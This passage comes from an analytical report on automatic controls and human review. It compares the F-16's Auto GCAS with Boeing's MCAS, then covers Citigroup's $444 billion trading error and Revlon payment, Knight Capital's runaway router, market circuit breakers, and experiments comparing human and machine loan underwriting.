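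The latest count of saves comes from Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16 and helped develop Auto GCAS. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that the head of the company's Israeli business, announcing the contract, credited the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. An undated page from the Air Force's laboratory, AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. These counts are more convincing than most claims about prevented accidents, because the system acts when a pilot has almost no time left to recover. In the student's case, the instructor and others used the head-up display recording to establish what had happened.

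But we can't tell from the number of saves whether pilots have started taking more risks. Lyons and colleagues worried that pilots who expected Auto GCAS to save them every time would fly more aggressively, and that they could use the chevrons to judge how close to the ground they could go. Ho and colleagues also found that the chevrons could change how pilots fly. If pilots did take more risks, the system would have to save them more often.

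The crash rate is a better test because it would reflect both the rescues and any extra risk-taking. A fighter specialist at AFRL said, in or shortly before 2022, that the system had "essentially solved" ground collisions for the newer F-16s that carried it. If so, any riskier flying could have reduced the benefit but has not cancelled it out.

### MCAS and the two crashes

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had. When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air (the angle of attack) was high, the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up further. To counter this, Boeing added MCAS, which moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down.

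The main account of how MCAS behaved is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from just one could activate MCAS. It worked only when the autopilot was off and the wing flaps were fully retracted. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with the trim switches on their control wheels. But if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. To stop it for good, the pilots had to use two cutout switches that disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor.

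Few pilots knew MCAS existed. Boeing left it out of the crew manuals and tried to persuade regulators not to require expensive simulator training, according to Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification*. Boeing also rejected an MCAS indicator light, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. An alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on about 80% of the fleet, Business Jet Traveler reported.

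Three flights met the same kind of fault:

| Flight | Difference between the sensors | What the crew did | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lion Air, the aircraft's flight before the accident | About 20° | Countered MCAS several times, then used the cutout switches and trimmed by hand | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | About 20° | Countered MCAS more than 20 times in six minutes; did not fully counter the last few | All 189 on board died |
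| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | About 59° | Apparently used the cutout switches, then reconnected the motor | All 157 on board died |

On the first of these flights, the captain turned the motor back on to see what would happen. The problem returned almost immediately, so the captain turned the motor off again for the rest of the flight. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts, but the next crew faced the same fault.

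Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual. The change described the repeated nose-down movements that a faulty sensor could cause and instructed pilots to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and apparently used them. But MCAS had already pushed the aircraft out of balance, so the pilots had to keep pulling hard to hold the nose up. About half a minute before impact, there were two brief electric trim inputs, which suggest that the trim motor had been reconnected, and MCAS then activated once more.

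### The pilot as a safety claim

To get the design approved, Boeing had to rate the severity of an unwanted MCAS activation. It chose "major", which ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic" and covers faults that might make the aircraft harder to control or increase the crew's workload. Boeing reasoned that pilots would readily notice the stabiliser moving, could keep the aircraft level without exceptional strength or skill, and would treat continuous movement as a runaway stabiliser, a fault for which they already had a procedure.

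The rating determines how strict the requirements are for the equipment, procedures and training, so the assumption about pilots influenced the aircraft's design. In the review rule, the loss that remains after review is p·(1−h)·L. A designer who believes h is close to 1 can accept a higher p, meaning a less reliable system. If the designer assumes pilots will catch 99% of faults and they catch only half, the remaining loss is 50 times the estimate.

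Boeing tested its assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turning, felt the control column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. On the real flights, the bad sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots were not an independent safeguard, because the fault that activated MCAS also distracted them from stopping it.

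The NTSB's main criticism was that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots, who had not responded as Boeing assumed on any of the three flights. It also criticised the FAA's certification guidance, which allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond correctly but did not clearly explain how to account for multiple alerts. The FAA and industry had warned in a joint 2002 study that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design. The NTSB recommended developing methods to test assumptions about pilots' responses, reassessing other airliners that relied on such assumptions, and designing displays that show pilots which action is most urgent.

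Boeing had evidence that pilots could respond slowly even without the extra alerts. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and called the situation "catastrophic", according to the House Transportation Committee (2020). Federal guidelines assumed a response within four seconds. Fortune (2020) reported that a Boeing employee wrote in an e-mail that "the reaction time was long" and asked whether to raise the risk rating. Boeing kept the four-second assumption. The test result appeared in six internal reports, but Boeing did not tell the FAA or its customers, according to CBS News, and the rules did not require it to. Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumption was wrong.

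The flight data from Ethiopia fit the slower figure. MCAS first moved the stabiliser for nine seconds. The captain began trimming the nose back up about three seconds after it stopped, or roughly 12 seconds after it started, and only partly reversed the movement.

During development, Boeing also made MCAS more powerful and widened the range of conditions in which it could act. Accounts differ on how well Boeing checked the consequences. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* reports that Boeing failed to redo its safety assessments for the new version. The NTSB notes that pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator after a change in 2016, and that Boeing left the hazard rating unchanged.

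### The redesign

After the crashes, Boeing kept MCAS automatic but made three main changes. The system now compares both sensors and does not act if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more, according to the FAA deputy administrator's testimony to Congress, reported by Air101 (2019). It can activate again only after the condition that triggered it has completely cleared. Boeing also limited how far MCAS can move the stabiliser, so that pilots can still control the nose with the column alone.

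The comparison would have kept MCAS off on all three flights, since the sensors differed by at least 20 degrees. With only two sensors, the system cannot determine which is wrong, as it could with a third by majority vote, so it stops acting when they disagree. Stopping is a sensible default for MCAS because pilots rarely fly at angles of attack high enough to need it. The other two changes protect against errors that the comparison misses, such as both sensors giving the same wrong reading. They also make it easier for pilots to respond as assumed, because the crew has to deal with one limited movement instead of a series.

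### Why the results were so different

Auto GCAS helps when the pilot has failed, without needing the pilot to do anything. The original MCAS also moved the controls without the pilots' approval, but Boeing's argument that it was safe depended on human review, because the pilots had to rescue the aircraft if the system failed. The crashes are therefore at least as much evidence against relying on an untested human override as against full automation.

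The consequences of a mistake also differed. If Auto GCAS fails to act, the pilot is no worse off than in an F-16 without it. If it acts needlessly, the aircraft usually climbs for a few seconds and the pilot may lose a shot at a target. When MCAS acted needlessly, it pushed an airliner towards the ground soon after take-off, and could do so repeatedly. The Auto GCAS engineers had made avoiding harm their first priority and built in checks to stop the system acting on bad data. The original MCAS could act on a faulty reading from one sensor even when the other sensor's reading was different.

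F-16 pilots also knew much more about Auto GCAS than the MAX crews knew about MCAS. They could see a recovery coming, recognised the manoeuvre and got the controls back within seconds. The MAX crews had to work out what was moving the stabiliser while other alarms were going off. Information as clear as the F-16's chevrons could have helped them, although responses to TCAS advisories show that pilots do not always respond correctly to clear information.

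Because the two systems differ in all these ways at once, comparing them cannot show how much each difference mattered. The three MCAS flights are easier to compare with each other. The crew that landed safely had no description of MCAS in their manuals, while the Ethiopian crew crashed even though the FAA had already published the symptoms and the procedure. Better information was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a safe landing, though it may well have improved the odds. The case for comparing the sensors' readings is stronger, because the recorded data show that this would have prevented the unwanted activations.

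The two systems are also unusual examples, well known because one saved lives and the other led to deaths. To support a general rule about automatic control, researchers would need evidence from many systems, chosen regardless of outcome and including those that rarely did anything noticeable. They would also need the number of flights on which each system could have acted, to compare rates of rescue and harm.

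## Trading and payment controls: warnings, blocks and halts

Unlike an aircraft in flight, a trading system can usually stop. A firm normally loses little by holding an order for a few minutes, so banks and exchanges can put several checks between a decision and its execution. Traders can click through soft blocks but not hard ones. Large payments often need approval from a second or third person, and exchanges can halt all trading. When these checks have failed, regulators have sometimes investigated closely enough to establish which ones worked.

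### The $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup Global Markets, Citigroup's London-based broker, meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created an order for $444 billion. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices behaviour in UK markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which is responsible for the soundness of banks, both fined the firm, and each published a detailed account in a *Final Notice* (2024).

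A client wanted to sell futures on a world share index, and the trader planned to offset part of the bank's resulting risk by selling the European shares in that index. A spreadsheet tool normally used for this was unavailable, so the trader typed the order directly into PTE, the order management system. PTE had one box for the dollar value of the basket and another for the number of index units. The trader entered 58 million in the units box, and each unit was worth about $7,684.

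The trader checked the size in only one field, which multiplied the number of units by the previous day's closing price. The price feed was down, and the software used −1 in place of the missing price, so the field read −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 08:48 | The team that monitors the bank's own trades hands over to another desk because of staff leave |
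| 08:54 | The trader enters 58 million in the wrong box |
| 08:56 | A pop-up lists 711 warnings; the trader overrides the soft blocks, then accepts a confirmation for about $196 billion |
| 08:56:40 | Selling begins; within six seconds, 284 alerts about large orders reach the covering desk's monitoring system |
| By 09:02 | An index of European shares is just over 4% below its previous close |
| 09:07 | The trader opens a risk system and sees an unexpected position |
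| 09:10:30 | After several attempts, the trader cancels the order |
| 09:31 | A second monitoring team e-mails the covering desk about the trade |

### A pop-up with 711 warnings

PTE put every warning into one pop-up of 711 lines, of which 65 were hard blocks and 646 were soft blocks. Only 18 lines were visible at a time, and the trader could proceed without scrolling. The trader could either cancel everything or override the soft blocks, and chose to override them, which cancelled only the orders that had hit a hard block.

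One of the soft blocks covered this mistake. It applied to any basket worth more than $100 million, and it activated. But the warning relied on the same missing price data as the field the trader had checked, so instead of showing $444 billion, it displayed a message at the bottom of the list that the value could not be found. The trader's check and the warning were not independent, because one broken data feed made both fail.

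Better data might not have prevented the error. The trader clicked "OK" on a final confirmation box that correctly showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

Traders on the desk had probably learned to treat these warnings as nuisance alerts. The desk handled trades far above the soft limits. The client's order that morning was worth over $1 billion, ten times the level at which a basket triggered a warning. In November 2020, another trader on the desk had closed a PTE pop-up about price limits without realising that it pointed to a real software fault. That trader said the pop-up appeared often because of problems with market data.

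The bank's internal auditors reported in August 2020 that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides of soft blocks in PTE were appropriate. The bank therefore had no estimate of h, the share of errors traders caught when a warning appeared.

### Where the $444 billion went

The FCA's figures follow the basket through the bank's two main systems, PTE and an algorithmic trading system called CitiSmart:

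| Stage | Orders | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by PTE's hard blocks | −58 | −$248 billion |
| Sent to CitiSmart | 291 | $196 billion |
| Not accepted (missing data or closed markets) | −7 | −$7 billion |
| Began trading | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended during trading | −242 | −$163 billion |
| Still open to trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

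The FCA's press release gives $255 billion as the amount blocked, which combines the $248 billion and the $7 billion. The last two figures probably exclude shares that had already been sold, since $189 billion minus $163 billion is $26 billion, not $24.6 billion, and the $1.4 billion difference equals the value of the shares sold. The trader cancelled the orders after 283 of the 284 had been partly carried out.

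Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the basket by value, but the remaining $24.6 billion was more than 400 times the intended trade. The bank sold 24 times as much as it meant to. It lost $48 million on the incident, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

The choice of algorithm limited the damage. The algorithm split each order into small pieces and spread them over the day in line with the usual trading volume, a common way to avoid moving the price. In 14 minutes it sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received. This gave the trader more time to respond than an instruction to sell immediately would have.

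### Missing limits and loose limits

A hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since May 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident, but the bank never introduced it in Europe.

The European desk instead had a hard limit of $2 billion on each order within a basket. Under that limit alone, the basket's 349 orders could have totalled almost $700 billion. Citigroup later cut the limit to $250 million, which would still allow about $87 billion in a basket with the same number of orders. Limits on individual orders therefore cannot replace a limit on the total.

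Two other controls had similar gaps. PTE had a hard block on orders larger than 95% of a share's average daily trading volume, but the block did not apply to orders that went through CitiSmart's algorithms. The FCA concluded it would have stopped the entire basket if it had applied. CitiSmart suspended trading in a share if the price moved by more than a set percentage after an order arrived. Staff had raised that threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it for the next two years. On the day, this control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion.

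Citigroup fixed all four problems within 11 days. It added the basket limit, extended the volume limit, reduced the limit on single orders, and returned the price threshold to 5%.

Hard blocks don't suit every order because they remove the reviewer from the individual case. A legitimate order above the limit cannot proceed until someone changes the limit or splits the order. Hard blocks work well when ordinary trades and serious errors are very different in size. For example, a $4 billion limit is 69 times the value of the trade that the London trader intended and less than a hundredth of the value entered by mistake. A soft block makes more sense for a $150 million basket, which could be a mistake or an ordinary trade, as long as these warnings are rare enough for the trader to read.

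Hard blocks also need protection from the people and software around them. On another Citigroup system, which gave clients automatic price quotes, traders changed the maximum trade size about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval, which they didn't know they needed. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit, but a hard block is little different from a soft block if traders can raise its limit themselves.

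In another incident, engineers removed some checks from the system that sent orders to exchanges because CitiSmart already performed them. A software bug then switched off several others, including one that caught duplicate orders. In May 2021 the system generated more than a million orders for a single share, at about 600 a second, before staff cancelled the parent order. The teams monitoring the algorithm had received no alert because the check that would have sent it was disabled.

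### The people who were watching

After the basket passed the trader's screen, two teams were responsible for noticing the problem. The first, the Algorithmic Service Desk, was on scheduled leave and had been short-staffed, with one position vacant for a year. The desk covering for it normally monitored orders from outside clients. It received the 284 alerts, each for an order worth more than $25 million, and could see that they all came from one trader, but did not escalate them.

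The covering desk noticed the market falling. Staff telephoned other trading desks and searched news services for the cause while answering clients' questions about it. They did not connect the fall with their own bank's orders, even though the evidence was in their monitoring system. They learned of the bank's involvement only after the trader had cancelled.

The second team's system filtered out all but eight of the 234 suspension alerts, so the team missed most of the basket's value. It sent its first e-mail 20 minutes after the cancellation, received no answer, and followed up four hours later.

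The trader found the error almost by accident at 09:07, when he or she opened the bank's risk system to check that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. The trader expected a position of about plus $1.1 billion but saw minus $800 million, growing quickly. Unlike the pop-up, this figure showed what the bank had sold, and it did not depend on the missing price or on the trader's belief about what the order contained.

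### Three approvals for the Revlon payment

Banks often respond to the risk of such errors by requiring more people to approve a transaction. The value of this serial approval depends on whether later approvers can notice what earlier ones missed.

In August 2020 Citibank was handling payments on a large loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. It meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest but sent about $900 million, according to Lake (2025), in *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning*. The payment repaid the loan three years early, mostly with Citibank's own money.

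The trial court's findings explain how three people approved it. To make this interest payment, staff had to enter it in the bank's loan software as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then direct the principal, the amount originally borrowed, to an internal account so that it would not leave the bank. This required them to complete three fields, named "front", "fund" and "principal". The person who entered the payment filled in only "principal". That person, a second who checked the entry and the senior manager who gave final approval all believed this one field was enough. The software warned that money would leave the bank, but the interest payment was meant to leave the bank anyway, and the warning did not give the amount.

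The bank discovered the mistake the next day, when staff compared its accounts. The law firm Choate (2022) reports that some lenders returned about $385 million, while others refused to return more than $500 million. A court ruled in February 2021 that they could keep the money, but an appeals court overturned that ruling in September 2022. Citigroup's chief executive, Jane Fraser, called the payment a "massive unforced error" and pointed to manual processes that needed automating, according to American Banker's *Citigroup wins appeal in $500 million Revlon transfer case*.

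Adding approvers does little to catch errors that come from a misunderstanding they all share. If each of three people misses one error in ten and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one error in 1,000. But suppose that 5% of errors come from a shared misunderstanding, so none of the three can catch them. All three will then miss about 51 errors in 1,000, and a fourth approver with the same training would barely reduce that number.

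Skitka's experiment with two-person crews, described earlier, found the same weakness in people who relied on one automated aid. The Citibank approvers also looked at the same screen and applied the same wrong rule. Requiring an approver to compare the amount leaving the bank with the interest due would have made catching the error much more likely, as would a hard block on payments far above the amount due.

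The bank had a similar failure in April 2024. An employee credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, and a second official assigned to check the transaction before processing also missed the error (Fortune, 2025). A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the entry appeared. As in the 2022 trading error and the Revlon case, the person who caught the mistake was looking at its effect on the accounts rather than at the original instruction.

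Citigroup told Lake that a payment of this size could not have been executed and that other controls would have stopped any money leaving. This is plausible because the sum was about 540 times the bank's market value, but those controls could still miss smaller errors. An internal report counted 13 near misses of at least $1 billion in 2023 and 10 in 2024. In these cases, the bank processed the wrong amount but was able to recover the money. Judging how well serial approval usually works would also require the number of errors that approvers caught before processing.

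### Knight Capital: 45 minutes without an automatic stop

On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a large US broker, traded for about 45 minutes and cost the company more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the cause to code that Knight had stopped using in 2003.

Knight's automated order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The old code had a counter that stopped it sending more once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the old code, which would now keep sending orders past that point if it ran.

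In late July 2012, technicians installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers to replace the old code. They missed the eighth, and no second technician checked the installation. The new software reused a setting that had once activated the old code. When customers' orders arrived with that setting on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled them correctly, but the eighth ran the old code.

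Knight received 212 customer orders that activated the faulty code. In response, the router sent millions of orders, which led to over four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. Its eventual loss was roughly $10 million per minute of trading.

From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff 97 e-mails that named the router and described an error with the old code. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on this warning before the market opened at 9:30, or used the e-mails afterwards to find the fault.

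Senior staff noticed large positions building up when the market opened, but their monitoring tool could not stop the router. The tool produced no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to know a limit already to see that a position had exceeded it. It also lagged when trading was heavy. The account collecting most of the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it.

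Even a much looser limit would have helped if Knight had connected it to the router. The final positions totalled about $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady rate, an automatic stop at $200 million, a hundred times the account's official limit, would have ended the trading in under two minutes. Knight had a similar automatic shutdown for some strategies in one trading group, but not for the router.

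The company had no procedure for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, and staff tried to repair the software while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which activated the old code there too and made the problem worse. Shutting down the router would have been disruptive, because it normally handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, but would have cost far less than letting it run.

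Knight automated its trading but relied on people to stop it, and stopping was where it most needed automation. No person could have usefully approved millions of separate orders in 45 minutes, so the case is not simply an argument against full automation. People would have been more useful before the market opened. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have found the missed server, and comparing the software on the eight servers does not rely on the first technician's memory or judgment.

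Nine months before this loss, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate real price quotes. Knight added controls to that system but did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under a rule requiring brokers to control such risks.

### Halting the whole market

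A market-wide halt, or circuit breaker, stops trading for everyone at once. The US version uses the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. If the index falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading in all shares and share options stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% causes another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The first two halts can each happen only once a day and do not apply after 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the close.

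Halts trigger automatically, without human approval. A halt is meant to give people time to think, find buyers and check whether their own systems are working properly. At Knight, by contrast, people had to decide to stop trading while the machines continued.

US exchanges adopted market-wide halts in 1988, after the crash of October 1987, and have had trouble finding the right thresholds. The halts did not operate in the "flash crash" of May 2010, when prices plunged and recovered within minutes. According to IEX (2020), a US stock exchange, the consensus was that they should have. The exchanges then lowered the thresholds and replaced the Dow Jones index with the broader S&P 500. In 2021, industry advisers rejected a 5% threshold because earlier halts had been triggered too easily.

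The current thresholds had their main test in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by exchanges, the brokerage industry's self-regulator and advisers from trading firms, gives the times:

| Date | Time the 7% halt began | S&P 500 at the close |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −7.6% |
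| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −5.2% |

On 16 March the halt came one second after the market opened, before most companies in the index had finished the auctions that set their opening prices. The index did not reach the 13% threshold on any of the four days.

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Its members ran the exchanges and traded on them, so they knew the system well but were judging their own rules. The World Federation of Exchanges, another industry body, studied trading around the halts in detail and found that, on average, returns stabilised and selling pressure eased after trading resumed.

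The main objection to circuit breakers is that they may cause the panic they are meant to prevent. As prices approach the threshold, traders may hurry to sell before trading halts, which pushes prices down faster. Economists call this the magnet effect. The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the March halts, which is evidence against the effect. But the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that price falls seemed to accelerate towards the threshold.

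Four halts in ten days cannot settle the question. Three came within six minutes of the opening, after bad overnight news, when prices would have fallen quickly with or without a threshold. No one can observe how those mornings would have gone without a halt. Markets often calm down after an extreme fall anyway, so calmer trading after a halt is weak evidence that the halt caused it.

### China's four-day experiment

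China's experience is the best-known case for a magnet effect. From 4 January 2016, the first trading day of the year, a 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds that day and again on 7 January, when the market closed less than half an hour after opening. Regulators suspended the system that evening, after four trading days.

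The narrow gap between the thresholds probably contributed to the problem. When trading resumed after the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would prevent everyone from selling until the next day. This gave investors a strong reason to sell at once, and on both days the market reached the second threshold within minutes. In the US, prices have to fall another six points to cause a second halt, which lasts only 15 minutes, and the market closes for the day only if the total fall reaches 20%.

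However, Chinese markets were already fragile after a crash the previous summer, and investors were worried about the falling currency and the expected end of a ban on selling by large shareholders. Prices might have fallen sharply under any rules. The comparison with the US suggests that the spacing of the thresholds matters, but two days of trading in one market are too little evidence to estimate how much.

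Halts also have to work together across markets. In March 2020, US share-index futures could fall only 5% overnight, and they reached that limit before three of the four halts. Investors could not see from futures prices how much further shares were likely to fall. The futures exchange later widened the limit to 7% to match the stock market's first threshold. It also arranged for futures to reopen five minutes before shares after a 15-minute halt, to give traders an indication of prices.

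### What the rules require

The US market access rule, adopted in 2010 as Rule 15c3-5, makes brokers responsible for limits on the orders they send to exchanges. Their controls must be reasonably designed to prevent orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds, duplicate other orders, or fall outside suitable price or size limits. Brokers must review the controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year. The rule does not specifically require a kill switch, a control that cancels all of a firm's open orders at once, but the SEC faulted Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

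MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders. Firms must also limit the price, value and volume of their orders and the number of messages they send, monitor trading in real time, and complete an annual self-assessment. The UK applied these rules as an EU member, and the FCA listed the same duties in its 2024 notice to Citigroup.

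The EU's standards for algorithmic trading, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, allow a firm to send an order that a limit has blocked, but only as a temporary exception for a specific trade. The firm's risk management staff must verify the request, and a designated person must authorise it. This is a useful middle tier between a soft block and a hard block. The review is independent only if the risk staff check the order against separate information, which the Revlon approvers did not do.

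These rules apply to AI agents as well as to older algorithms. MiFID II defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer decides details such as an order's timing, price or quantity, with limited or no human intervention. An AI agent that chooses its own trades fits that definition. The US rule applies to a broker's orders however they originate. None of these rules requires a person to approve each order, which would be impractical for most strategies at the speed of modern trading.

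FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, addressed human approval of AI agents' actions in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025. It listed agents acting without human validation and approval among the risks, and suggested that firms consider where to put a person in the loop. It did not set a threshold above which a person must approve a trade.

Firms making that choice have good reason to reserve human approval for a few unusual orders. The Citigroup trader approved a $196 billion order after clicking past hundreds of warnings, and someone approving an AI agent's routine trades all day could easily fall into the same habit. Limits on total exposure can cover the other orders, as long as neither the agent nor its users can raise them.

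## Bank loans and money-laundering alerts: measuring what reviewers add

Large trading errors are too rare to show how often a reviewer helps. Lending is easier to study, because a lender makes thousands of similar decisions and learns within a few years which borrowers repaid. Several lenders have let researchers compare people, machines and combinations of the two, sometimes by assigning cases at random. Banks also employ people to review alerts about possible money laundering. The value of that review depends heavily on which transactions the software flags.

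### Car loans decided by a person or a machine

In 2013 one of the ten largest US car lenders introduced software that decided loan applications on its own. The lender kept its human underwriters, who decide whether to lend and on what terms, and randomly assigned each application to the software or an underwriter with equal probability. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) compared the results in *Rise of the Machines*. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to 140,000 loans.

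Loans underwritten by people earned a profit of 26.4%. The machine's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, a 10.2% improvement. They were also 1.6 points less likely to default, a 6.8% reduction, which implies that about 24% of the human-underwritten loans defaulted. The machine's loans carried annual interest rates 0.44 points higher, so some of the extra profit came from higher prices rather than better judgment of risk. The comparison also leaves out any business the lender lost to competitors offering cheaper loans.

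The machine's advantage was largest for the riskiest borrowers. Its loans were 4.1 points more profitable among the quarter of borrowers with the lowest credit scores, compared with 1.9 points among the quarter with the highest. Its lead also grew with the complexity of the loan, which Jansen and colleagues defined as the expected size of the error in forecasting whether the loan will default. According to the published version of *Rise of the Machines*, people and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but human underwriters' results fell sharply on riskier and more complex loans while the machine's stayed fairly steady.

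Part of the gap came from the underwriters' incentives. Loans worth more than 125% of the car's value needed an exception and carried a higher interest rate. Neither applied to loans just under that limit, so an underwriter who wanted to win a customer could offer an attractive price there. Underwriters approved an unusual number of risky borrowers just below 125% and charged them less than the machine did. After three years, the machine's loans in this range had a default rate 8 points (38%) lower than the human-underwritten loans and were 7.5 points more profitable.

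Economists call this an agency problem, because the person making the decision has different interests from the person or firm they act for. The software had no interests that would favour loans just under the limit.

### Sending the hard cases to people

Many tiered systems let the machine decide routine cases and send the difficult ones, where it makes more mistakes, to a person. People also make more mistakes on difficult cases, and the car-loan results suggest that their performance can fall faster than the machine's as cases get harder.

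Suppose a model misjudges 5% of easy applications and 20% of hard ones, while an underwriter misjudges 5% and 30%. Sending the hard applications to the underwriter would add ten errors per hundred hard applications, even though the model correctly flagged them as the ones it was more likely to get wrong. In the review rule, a model's low confidence in a case indicates a high p (the chance that its decision is wrong) but not the value of h (the share of those errors that a person would catch).

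The underwriters in the experiment made decisions in place of the machine instead of checking its decisions, so the result does not rule out human review of hard cases. An underwriter who sees the machine's answer and changes it only for a good reason might do better than an underwriter or the machine alone. The software dates from 2013, so the result does not depend on recent advances in AI.

### Giving lenders more discretion

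An experiment with suppliers gives a more favourable picture of human judgment. Many companies let their business customers pay weeks after delivery, which amounts to lending them money. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) studied 428 such lenders that subscribed to Credit2B, a credit-scoring service. Its neural network predicted whether each customer would pay on time, and the service recommended a credit limit.

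In November 2018 the researchers randomly gave half of the lenders an on-screen slider. It started at the recommended limit, and lenders could move it up or down to reflect their own knowledge of the customer. The other lenders saw only the recommendation. They could still depart from it somewhat, but many worked for employers that restricted this. The experiment therefore compared more discretion with less, and Costello and colleagues cautioned that it did not test people against the machine.

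Lenders with the slider increased their departures from the recommended limits by 18% more than the control group did. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, and their total lending did not change measurably. Over the next three months, their customers' payment records and credit scores improved more than those of the control group's customers.

The improvement in credit risk came entirely from private companies with no public financial statements and no social media accounts. Extra discretion made no detectable difference for public companies or for private ones with social media accounts. Lenders probably had information about the least visible companies that the model lacked. One supplier said in a survey that its rapport with certain clients made it more comfortable with them than their scores alone would have.

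Reviewers' discretion increased credit risk among customers that several lenders were competing for. But these lenders also received more orders afterwards, so they may have knowingly accepted more risk to win sales. The model was trained only to predict late payment, so an override can look like a mistake on that measure and still be good for the company.

### Loan officers who correct an AI

At a lender in China's Zhejiang province, loan officers made the lending decisions until 2020. An AI then ran lending without human intervention from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, the AI has made recommendations and officers have had the final say. The company brought officers back after regulators capped its interest rates at 24%, which limited how much more the AI could charge risky borrowers. Competition was also pushing the company towards a wider range of small businesses.

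*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers at one company approved in 2024. An AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company then randomly assigns the application to an officer, who typically meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who handled the application.

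The officers were much more generous than the AI, which had recommended rejecting 61% of these loans. On average, they lent 27% more than it suggested, for eight months longer and at 14.5% interest instead of 18.2%. Chen and colleagues estimated what each loan would have earned on the AI's terms and compared this with what it actually earned. Officers increased profit by an average of 0.209% of the amount lent, but they reduced it on about 43% of loans. The results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.2 percentage points.

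Officers did better when their notes recorded soft information, meaning facts that are hard to turn into data, such as whether a borrower's children would help to repay. They did worse when they were busy, under pressure or personally connected to the borrower. The table shows the estimates converted to percentage points of the amount lent, each compared with loans without that circumstance.

| Circumstance | Change in what the officer added |
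| --- | --- |
| Notes mention support from the borrower's family | +0.46 |
| Notes explain a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.44 |
| A client or acquaintance referred the borrower | +0.22 |
| Approval at the busiest times (10–11 a.m. and 4–5 p.m.) | −0.23 |
| Approval on a working day close to a national holiday | −0.38 |
| Officer asked for information the AI had already processed | −0.48 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in the number of approvals | −0.70 |
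| Officer and borrower came from the same place | −1.00 |
| Borrower also had loans from other institutions | −1.47 |

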